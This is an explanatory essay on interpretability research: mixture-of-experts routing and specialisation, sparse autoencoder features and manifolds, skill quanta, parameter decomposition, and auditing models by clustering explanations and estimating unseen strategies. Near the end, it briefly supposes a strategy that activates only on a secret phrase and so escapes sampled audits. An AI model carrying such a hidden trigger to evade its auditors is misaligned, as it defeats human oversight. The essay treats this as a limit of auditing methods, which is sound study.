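Without a correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts, and the rest barely train. Developers often add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. The penalty makes specialisation possible by keeping every expert in training, but it can also blur that specialisation. For example, if a training batch contains only maths, perfect balance in a layer with 64 experts would spread the maths over all of them, so no small group could become the maths experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that small batches have this effect because a single text mostly stays on one topic. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves for a simplified case that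 balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens have in common.

Training can also encourage specialisation. In *EMO* (2026), the router first picks a pool of experts for each document, then sends every token in the document only to experts in that pool. Groups of experts can then specialise in different topics without anyone labelling the topics.

Some models have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. These can make the other experts more specialised by handling the processing that all text requires. They also make part of the computation the same for every token.

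### Too many routes for a list

Choosing 2 of 8 experts gives 28 possible pairs. A model with 32 such layers has 28³² possible routes, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which gives about 1.4 trillion possible combinations per layer.

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) traced each token's path by recording only the top expert at each layer, and found that tokens concentrated on a small fraction of the possible paths. That fraction can still include many paths. A model with 32 layers and 8 experts per layer has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible paths, and a billionth of that is 8 × 10¹⁹.

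Even when the router sends two tokens to the same two experts, it can weight those experts differently, such as 0.73 and 0.27 for one token and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. Routing therefore both recombines experts and blends their outputs in varying proportions. It would amount to switching between a few strategies only if the selections made in different layers kept occurring in the same combinations.

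### What happens at a boundary

While the selection stays the same, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. The output can jump when an unselected expert's score passes a selected expert's score. In the example, suppose expert 3's score rises past expert 2's score of 1.0. Expert 3 then takes over expert 2's weight of 0.27, and the output jumps from 1.92 to 3.54. The jump equals that weight multiplied by the difference between the two experts' outputs, or 0.27 × 6. *ReMoE* (2024) removes such jumps by routing with a ReLU, which lets each expert's weight rise gradually from zero.

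A jump usually replaces only one expert. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input drifting at random will almost certainly reach its first boundary at a tie between two experts. If the router selects eight experts, the other seven stay in place. The researchers also smoothed the jumps in existing models by blending in experts that had narrowly missed selection. This improved performance, so the models don't seem to need the sharp boundaries.

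Small rounding differences can change which experts process a token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text in two software systems that round numbers slightly differently. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. If every route were a separate strategy, rounding alone would have changed the strategy for nearly every token.

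The predictions changed much less. The average divergence between the two systems' probabilities was only 0.0015, where 0 means identical. It fell by half when the researchers forced the second system to use the first one's routes, so the different routes did have some effect. Most boundary crossings hardly affect the predictions, but a few change them a lot. Tokens whose probability changed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a comparable dense model, which has no routing.

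### The standing committee

Even if individual routes are too numerous to list, different topics might use different groups of experts. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), some studies from 2024 found experts for broad subjects such as biology or coding, while others found that routing mostly followed individual tokens and syntax.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few experts handle much of the processing in every subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains and studied the models OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each question, they recorded the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token. They then averaged these probabilities by domain and ranked the experts.

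An expert was a candidate for the "standing committee" if it ranked among the top k in more than 80% of domains. The researchers then kept only the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency across domains.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 0 | 2 | 0 |
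| Average overlap between domains' top experts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Committee size in three sample layers | 2–3 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| Committee's share of routing weight | 30–44% | 61–71% | 51–67% |

Two sets of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 0.78, so an overlap of 0.87 means that most domains had nearly identical top experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a committee even though its shared experts should already handle the processing that inputs have in common. But the claim that committees receive most of the routing weight doesn't hold for OLMoE's three sample layers.

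Reading the router at the last token probably exaggerates the overlap. Multiple-choice questions on any subject can end with the same words, and at that point the model is about to give the same kind of answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in late layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model read them. Expert use diverged once the model started to answer the question. They suggest that the late layers were preparing the standard opening of a response, whatever the topic. They didn't see a comparable overlap in a model that wasn't trained to reason before answering.

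### Specialists in small things

Other studies find plenty of specialisation, though rarely one expert per subject. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert from the text where its output was largest. One expert in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3 responded to Iranian provinces and districts. Most descriptions let a second language model tell which texts strongly activated the expert, with scores above 0.8 out of 1.

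These descriptions may cover only part of what an expert does, because they come from its strongest responses. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues instead found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert for a single subject would have all 20 in one group, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The exact figures depend on the choice of 50 groups, but experts seem to combine many unrelated specialities. This may be partly because topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert.

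The same expert can contribute different mechanisms on different inputs, so two prompts can follow the same route and still use different computations.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile many of these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by looking at the neurons inside experts. They measured how much each neuron in six models contributed to the output on chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. For each type of text, they then selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most.

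| Comparison | Overlap between selected neurons |
|---|---|
| Two samples of the same type of text | 58–74% |
| Different types of text | 15–24% |
| Random selection | about 6% |

For a given type of text, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons that only that type used, and the router tended to send more of that text to those experts. But the same experts also held neurons for other types. Topic can therefore influence routing even though no expert is reserved for a single topic. Some of the sharing between topics comes from tokens that occur in all of them.

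Task format also affected which neurons were selected. Multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same type of text shared about 35% of their selected neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Grouping prompts by their selected neurons might therefore sort them by subject, format or a combination of the two.

### Predicting a topic versus doing the work

Routing contains a lot of information about the input. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a simple classifier identified the type of task from routing alone with over 92% accuracy. But an expert that only processed equals signs would help to identify maths prompts even if it did no maths. To find out what an expert contributes, researchers have to remove it or change how much the model uses it.

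*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. Each test compared, at 200 token positions, the effect of removing the active expert that ranked highest on a given measure with that of removing the lowest-ranked one. The tests covered four measures, including how often the router chose the expert and its average weight, at five layers in each of three models. None of the 60 combinations gave a reliable difference. An expert's weight on the particular token did predict its importance, but only slightly and only in OLMoE's last layer.

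Redundancy among experts explains much of this. In OLMoE's layers 0 to 9, removing seven of a token's eight active experts at one layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, which lowers that probability by about 35%. So in layers 0 to 9, a difference in routes is only weak evidence of a difference in mechanism.

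The standing committee seemed much more necessary. When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked it for all tokens at a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to 12% at layer 2, 9% at layer 10 and 3% at layer 26. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so blocking the committee may have stopped the model from giving usable answers, as well as impairing its knowledge. The researchers didn't block random experts for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

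### A test with controls

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) included that comparison. They studied Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. They used routing data to choose 16 experts for each of six categories, and fixed their predictions before removing any experts. They counted a group as a module if removing it damaged its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any related category.

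The table shows the rise in loss. The random figure is the upper end of the range for random experts.

| Experts removed | Own category | Random experts | Worst-affected related category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
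| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | 0.35 |

Removing the sixth group of experts, for general knowledge, did no more damage than removing random experts. The Arabic, Spanish and maths groups met the criteria, but only Arabic still did when the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. The maths result also depended on the measure. When the researchers measured accuracy instead of loss, removing the maths experts lowered it by 16 percentage points on maths questions and 11 on general questions, although these tests used only 25 and 80 questions respectively.

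The strict cut-off obscures a fairly clear double dissociation between Arabic and Spanish. Removing the Arabic experts raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on Spanish, while removing the Spanish experts raised it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. The two languages therefore depend on partly separate experts, but the model could still use the same strategy for both, applying one procedure to different stored words. Similarly, one circuit in the Markov-chain networks processed different chains.

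Blocking the most widely used experts also reduced performance less in Command A+ than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Command A+, blocking up to 32 of them lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMLU by only about 11 percentage points. These experts may matter more in some models than in others, though the two studies chose and blocked experts differently.

### Sending tokens to other experts

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing for translations of the same text. Early and late layers used different experts for different languages, while middle layers used similar sets of experts across languages, especially those the model understood well. No expert that clearly favoured non-English text also clearly favoured maths or medicine. Changing the router's scores can show whether an expert is useful for inputs that wouldn't normally reach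 it.

The researchers then raised the scores of middle-layer experts that the models used for maths in English, and gave the models maths problems in ten other languages.

| Model | Experts boosted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% |

The gains are small, and the researchers tuned the method separately for each model. But boosting experts outside the middle layers made performance worse, so the gains can't come from disturbing the router in general. The middle-layer experts seem to compute something useful for maths in several languages.

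Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found that most experts in the three models they tested showed little preference for a domain. When they increased the weights for the few experts that favoured sentiment analysis, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on that task rose from 60.8% to 62.4%, and when they decreased those weights, it fell to 55.6%. This shows that these experts contribute to sentiment analysis, but not that they carry out a separate strategy for it.

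### Models without a router

Dense models may group inputs in similar ways, because the groups come from the activations, not the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that a router only multiplies activations by fixed numbers, so tokens with similar activations must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. If maths and ordinary web text use different experts, earlier layers have caused this by giving them different activations, which a dense model can do too. Earlier research also found that the middle layers of dense models represent different languages in similar ways.

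A dense model has no step that shuts off most of a layer. Every neuron can contribute to every token, so a change of strategy would have to come from the activations themselves, and it would be harder to trace without a list of chosen experts. Individual neurons are also harder to match to specific concepts. Herbst and colleagues tested how well single neurons could identify 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages. Neurons in OLMoE's experts did better than those in OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

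Even models built to choose between parts haven't developed a short list of modes, so there is little reason to assume that a dense model has one, though it could still switch between strategies.

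## Is there a fixed list of parts behind all the computations?

A network could have too many strategies to list and still build them all from a limited set of parts, just as people build endless sentences from a dictionary of words. Neurons, heads and experts are poor candidates for these parts, partly because designers choose how many there are, so researchers try to extract better ones from trained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique and complete and its parts cannot be divided further. The size of a canonical set would be a fact about the network, but if no such set exists, the number of parts researchers find may just reflect their extraction method.

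### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The most common source of features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations. A simple version works in two steps:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

The first line measures how active feature i is in the activation x. The second multiplies each feature's direction, dᵢ, by that feature's activity, sums the results and adds a constant b. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers choose the strength of the penalty and the number of features (the dictionary size).

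A larger dictionary often breaks one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In one example Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting may reveal finer detail, but the penalty can also favour features for combinations that add no information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so it needs only one active feature. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the first dictionary would have 40 features and the second 400.

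Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and took any improvement in reconstruction as a sign that the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other features resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

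The researchers then tested whether a large dictionary's features could be split into parts. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, and it represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time.

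The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the features in the larger dictionaries may be more than combinations of these parts. Still, the smaller dictionaries were incomplete and many features in the larger ones could be split, so none of the sizes Leask and colleagues tried gave a canonical list. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

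### A smooth curve cut into features

Splitting can also happen when a network represents a quantity that varies smoothly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. For example, after 42 characters of a 50-character line, there is room for "tin" but not "aluminum". The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the line width and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

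The researchers found ten features for the character count. One was active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a continuous, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the model's position on this curve with the position for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

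The model also uses the curve smoothly. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so the two align when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any line width. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads estimate the remaining space more precisely. This is good evidence of a continuum inside a large language model, even though the final choice between a word and a line break is discrete.

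A circle shows why the edges of such features need not correspond to anything in the network. Suppose n features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and an ideal autoencoder describes each point on the circle as a blend of the two nearest directions. With four features, a point on one of the directions needs a single activation of 1, while a point halfway between two directions needs two activations of 0.71, which total 1.41. If the penalty equals the total activation, its average over the circle is tan(π/n)/(π/n).

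| Features | Angle between neighbours | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row. Adding features always lowers the penalty slightly, so there is no natural point at which to stop. Rotating all the features by 10° would leave the table unchanged, so the places where one feature takes over from another are arbitrary.

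Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling gradually until they had added dozens of features. In a language model, common curves could use up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. The researchers assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss from describing a concept with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of size N finds is proportional to

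N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

This may not happen in practice. When the researchers also varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from additional features at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The researchers consider this case more realistic but do not determine which case applies to language models.

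Studies of real models give mixed evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, which represents days, years, colours and temperatures along curves or curved surfaces. The autoencoders spread each shape over more features than its dimensions required. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many different sets of features can describe the same curve equally well, which could explain why repeated training runs produce different sets.

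Gurnee and colleagues, however, found that dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, and they suggest this is because the start of the line provides a fixed point, which a circle lacks. Some splitting still occurred, with three features covering roughly the same range but responding differently to line width. The similar ranges show that a method can divide a curve the same way repeatedly even though the curve has no breaks.

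Counting whole curves instead of features might give a shorter and more stable list. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how strongly one feature's activity predicted another's. They recovered several known curves and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They treat the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

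### Skills as the parts

A list could also consist of skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn discrete "quanta", each of which is a fact or skill that a network either has or lacks. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, although some abilities appear suddenly. If the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), a network that has learned the first n quanta has

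loss above the minimum ∝ n^−α

Many small jumps then add up to a smooth curve. The loss of most Pythia models fell with size as if α were 0.083. At that rate, halving the loss above the minimum would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. Each network would have a definite number of quanta, but larger networks would have far more.

To look for quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Tokens that depend on the same skill should have similar gradients, so they clustered the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many of the clusters were coherent, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence.

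The researchers chose the number of clusters, 400, themselves. Their method also assumes that each token depends on one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The theory has succeeded in describing scaling with model size, but according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

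Gurnee and colleagues point out that one of the 400 clusters was for predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude 3.5 Haiku performs the same task using internal representations that vary smoothly along curves. If the small Pythia model works similarly, a skill can be a distinct item in a list of behaviours even though the computation behind it is continuous.

Skills can also depend on one another, which makes them harder to count. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) trained networks to tell whether the number of 1s among certain input digits was odd or even. Four simple skills each used four digits, and a composite skill used all 16. When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one. Without them, none of 40 did, even after 2 billion examples. The networks probably solve the simple problems first and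 then combine the answers, so a researcher could count either five skills or four skills and a way of combining them.

The same study found that skills do not have their own neurons. In networks with two composite skills, the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one skill. Brief retraining often recovered some of the other skill, though this varied between networks. They also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to only what it needed for Python code. After retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the lowest attribution scores. Discrete skills could still exist, but researchers could not list them by sorting neurons into groups.

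### Dividing the weights

Features describe a network's activations, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for parts that meet three conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

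For example, a layer that turns (p, q) into (2p, 3q) can be divided into a part that computes (2p, 0) and a part that computes (0, 3q). On the input (5, 0), the second part outputs (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the layer's output.

Braun and colleagues use attribution scores to estimate which parts an input needs. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their method found the known mechanisms in toy networks, including some spread over several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a version that needs less compute and learns which parts matter by randomly weakening the others. In this version, each part can read from only one direction and write to only one.

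One of its test networks compresses five inputs into two dimensions, passes them through a middle layer that leaves them unchanged, and expands them again. The method found seven parts of significant size, presumably five for the inputs and two for the middle layer. The middle layer needs at least two parts because each part can carry only one dimension. But any two perpendicular directions would work equally well, so a network can determine how many parts there are without determining what they are.

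*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, which makes it harder to label a part as unnecessary by mistake. Some parts have a clear role. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Most parts in the attention layers span several heads.

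The decomposition had 9,972 parts in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or about 2%. This fits the idea that computations recombine a shared set of parts, but the decomposition is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the parts that each token seemed to need, the model performed about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. A short search for harmful removals found ones that changed the predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long found ones that changed them drastically. The parts that the method labels unnecessary can therefore matter in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every possible combination.

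### Does the network determine the length of the list?

The best evidence for a fixed list comes from the same study. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 parts. Each of the four runs used 6,500 to 7,000 parts. They also tested transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the room available.

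The difference arises because parameter decomposition penalizes needless splitting. Suppose a mechanism doubles a number, and the method splits it into two specialists that each double the number on different inputs. The output must stay correct even when the unneeded specialist is on. But with both on, the output would be four times the input instead of twice, so the split fails. The researchers report the same stable count in every other model they have decomposed, though these were all small.

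The best argument against a list of fixed length is that the number of parts still depends on other settings. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 includes parts active at least once in a million tokens, while a different cut-off gives 9,972 for the main decomposition. The researchers also added a penalty on frequently used parts, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs. A stronger or weaker penalty might divide the weights differently.

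For sparse autoencoders, the number of parts seems to be mostly set by the researcher. With parameter decomposition, the count no longer depends on how many parts the method has room for. This is progress, but the number would be more convincing if it also stayed the same under different penalties and cut-offs. The parts would also have to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the method has so far worked only on models with up to about 100 million parameters.

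Even a fixed list of parts would not provide a list of strategies, because there are too many combinations of parts, as there are with routes through a mixture-of-experts model. The number of ways to choose 205 parts from 9,972 has more than 430 digits.

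## Can an auditor list a model's strategies by sampling and clustering?

An auditor could try to list a network's strategies without first listing its parts. They would run the network on many inputs, explain each output, group similar explanations, and check each group for a strategy the network shouldn't use. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums, and researchers now use the name for models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

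### The horse and the copyright tag

SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. The researcher makes the heatmap by passing the score backwards through the model, with each unit dividing its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares therefore add up to the original score. The researcher then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them by similarity.

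SpRAy chooses the number of clusters by calculating a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the similarities between heatmaps and looking for a jump. For two groups of 50 identical heatmaps, with no similarity between the groups, the eigenvalues start 0, 0, 1.02, 1.02, and the jump after the second value indicates two groups. For a chain of 100 heatmaps, each similar only to its neighbours, they start 0, 0.0005, 0.002, 0.005, 0.008, with no clear jump. Unlike k-means, this check can therefore suggest that there are no groups, although real heatmaps often fall between these extremes.

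Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its dataset had a source tag in the corner, naming the copyright holder, and the classifier had learned to look for it. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that it was seeing a horse, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy found four groups of horse images:

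- images where the classifier relied on a horse and rider
- portrait-format images where it relied on the tag
- images where it relied on hurdles and other signs of riding
- landscape-format images where it relied on the tag

The second and fourth groups look like one strategy, probably split in two because the tag appeared in different places in the resized heatmaps. So even in this successful case, the number of groups doesn't quite match the number of strategies.

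The method also worked on a neural network, where it showed that some aeroplane classifications depended on the padding the researchers had added to make images square. This padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane images, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this dependence when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

### From heatmaps to prototypes

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore clustered the contributions of neurons in a network's inner layers. For each class of image, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these contributions and used the centre of each distribution as a prototype, or typical strategy. An auditor can inspect the prototypes once, then match each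 new image to the closest one automatically.

The analysis showed that a network recognised cartons partly by a Chinese watermark. A cluster of unusual images showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using the cats as evidence of a carton. The cats got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number of prototypes, which the user has to choose. More prototypes also made the results less stable across different subsets of the data.

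Dreyer and colleagues tested the matching step on groups of eight related animal classes, treating each class as a known strategy. Depending on the network, 56–71% of new images matched the right prototype, compared with 12.5% by chance. This accuracy is useful for sorting images but too low to establish which strategy the network used on a particular image.

Later tools rely less on a fixed set of clusters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns a model's neurons into a searchable database, so an auditor can compare what the model has learned with the concepts it ought to use. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model using features from a reference panel of models, and reports whatever those features don't cover as a residual. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) still uses clustering.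 It finds clusters in small Pythia models that persist in larger ones, but notes that other settings could move the boundaries between them.

### A test with planted shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on networks whose shortcuts they already knew. In the datasets below, each class had 490 images that fitted the shortcut and 10 that didn't. The table shows how many of the images in SpRAy's smaller group belonged there.

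| Planted shortcut | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 |
| Colour cast from a hospital's equipment | no usable group | 8 of 11 |
| Gender, in a task about hair colour | no usable group | no usable group |

Delzer and Bender suggest that the watermark was difficult partly because its opacity varied continuously, whereas the tag on the horse photographs was present or absent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the background brightness also varied continuously. The watermark also covered only a small part of the image, and ten faces may have been too varied to form a consistent pattern.

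Some of the failures might have been useful to a real auditor. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy grouped images by background colour, which seems to have been an accidental shortcut. In the hospital images, it picked out a few with a black bar across them.

The good results also depended on manual work, because standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. The researchers plotted the data in many ways and drew the groups by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same. One plotting method tended to split the largest group into several, while another often arranged the images smoothly by the strength of the shortcut.

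### Four assumptions

This kind of audit assumes that groups exist, that the explanations capture the mechanism, that the sample covers every group, and that new inputs can be matched to the groups. The table shows how each assumption can fail under each account of how networks vary their computation.

| Assumption | Switching | Graded mixture | Recombined parts | Continuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
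| Groups exist | True, but one strategy may form several clusters | Clusters are common blends, not single mechanisms | Few selections of parts recur often enough to form a group | Any boundary is arbitrary |
| Explanations capture the mechanism | Two strategies that use the same evidence look identical | Explanations omit weak mechanisms that decide close cases | Explanations omit parts that matter only in combination | A cut-off can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one |
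| The sample covers the groups | A rare strategy may be missing | A rare balance of familiar mechanisms may be missing | Every part may appear, but not a harmful combination | The ends of the range may be missing |
| New inputs match a group | Works unless the strategy is new | One label hides the other mechanisms at work | The closest group may share only some of the parts | Nearly identical inputs can get different labels |

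A complete list of clusters would be a complete list of strategies only if the model switches between strategies. Even then, the auditor needs a large enough sample and explanations that distinguish the strategies.

### How large a sample?

If a network uses a strategy on a share p of inputs, a random sample of n inputs misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

An auditor usually needs more than one example to find a strategy, because a single odd explanation looks like noise. The table assumes a strategy used on 1 input in 10,000 and a clustering method that needs at least five examples.

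| Sample size | Chance of no examples | Chance of fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 99.98% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 82% |
| 92,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A network may also have many rare strategies. If it has 100 and uses each on a different 1 in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 30,000 inputs will miss about five strategies on average. The chance of seeing all 100 is about 0.6%.

These figures depend on the sample resembling the inputs the network will receive in use. If a strategy appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and no test prompt contains that phrase, a larger sample from the same source won't reveal it.

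### Estimating what the sample missed

An auditor doesn't know in advance how often rare strategies occur, but the sample gives some indication of how much is missing. I. J. Good published the standard method for estimating this in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), they developed it to estimate probabilities in language for codebreaking.

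The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, meaning the chance that the next input belongs to a group not yet seen, is

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one member. To see why this works, imagine removing one input from the sample. It would be new to someone who had seen only the rest if, and only if, it was the sole member of its group. If 20 of 5,000 inputs are alone in their groups, the estimate is 20/5,000, or 0.4%.

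A low estimate doesn't rule out rare strategies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate's error which, at 95% confidence, is

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / n)

The worst-case limit on the estimate's error is 7.2 percentage points for a sample of 5,000 and 2.9 for 30,000. The actual error will often be much smaller. But even if every group in the sample of 5,000 has several members, unseen strategies could together account for up to 7% of inputs without violating the guarantee.

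An auditor who sees a strategy only once or twice may also be unable to judge whether it works. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that appear in the sample fewer times than a chosen minimum.

### When the list depends on the threshold

Good–Turing estimation requires a rule for when two inputs belong to the same group. If the mechanisms form a continuum, that rule largely determines the estimate. Suppose a network's computation depends on a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an auditor with 5,000 inputs divides that range into equal intervals.

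| Width of each interval | Possible groups | Groups found | Estimated unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | about 0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 993 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 3,935 | 61% |

The network and the sample are the same in every row, but the first auditor would conclude that the list was complete, and the third would conclude that most of the next inputs would use a new strategy.

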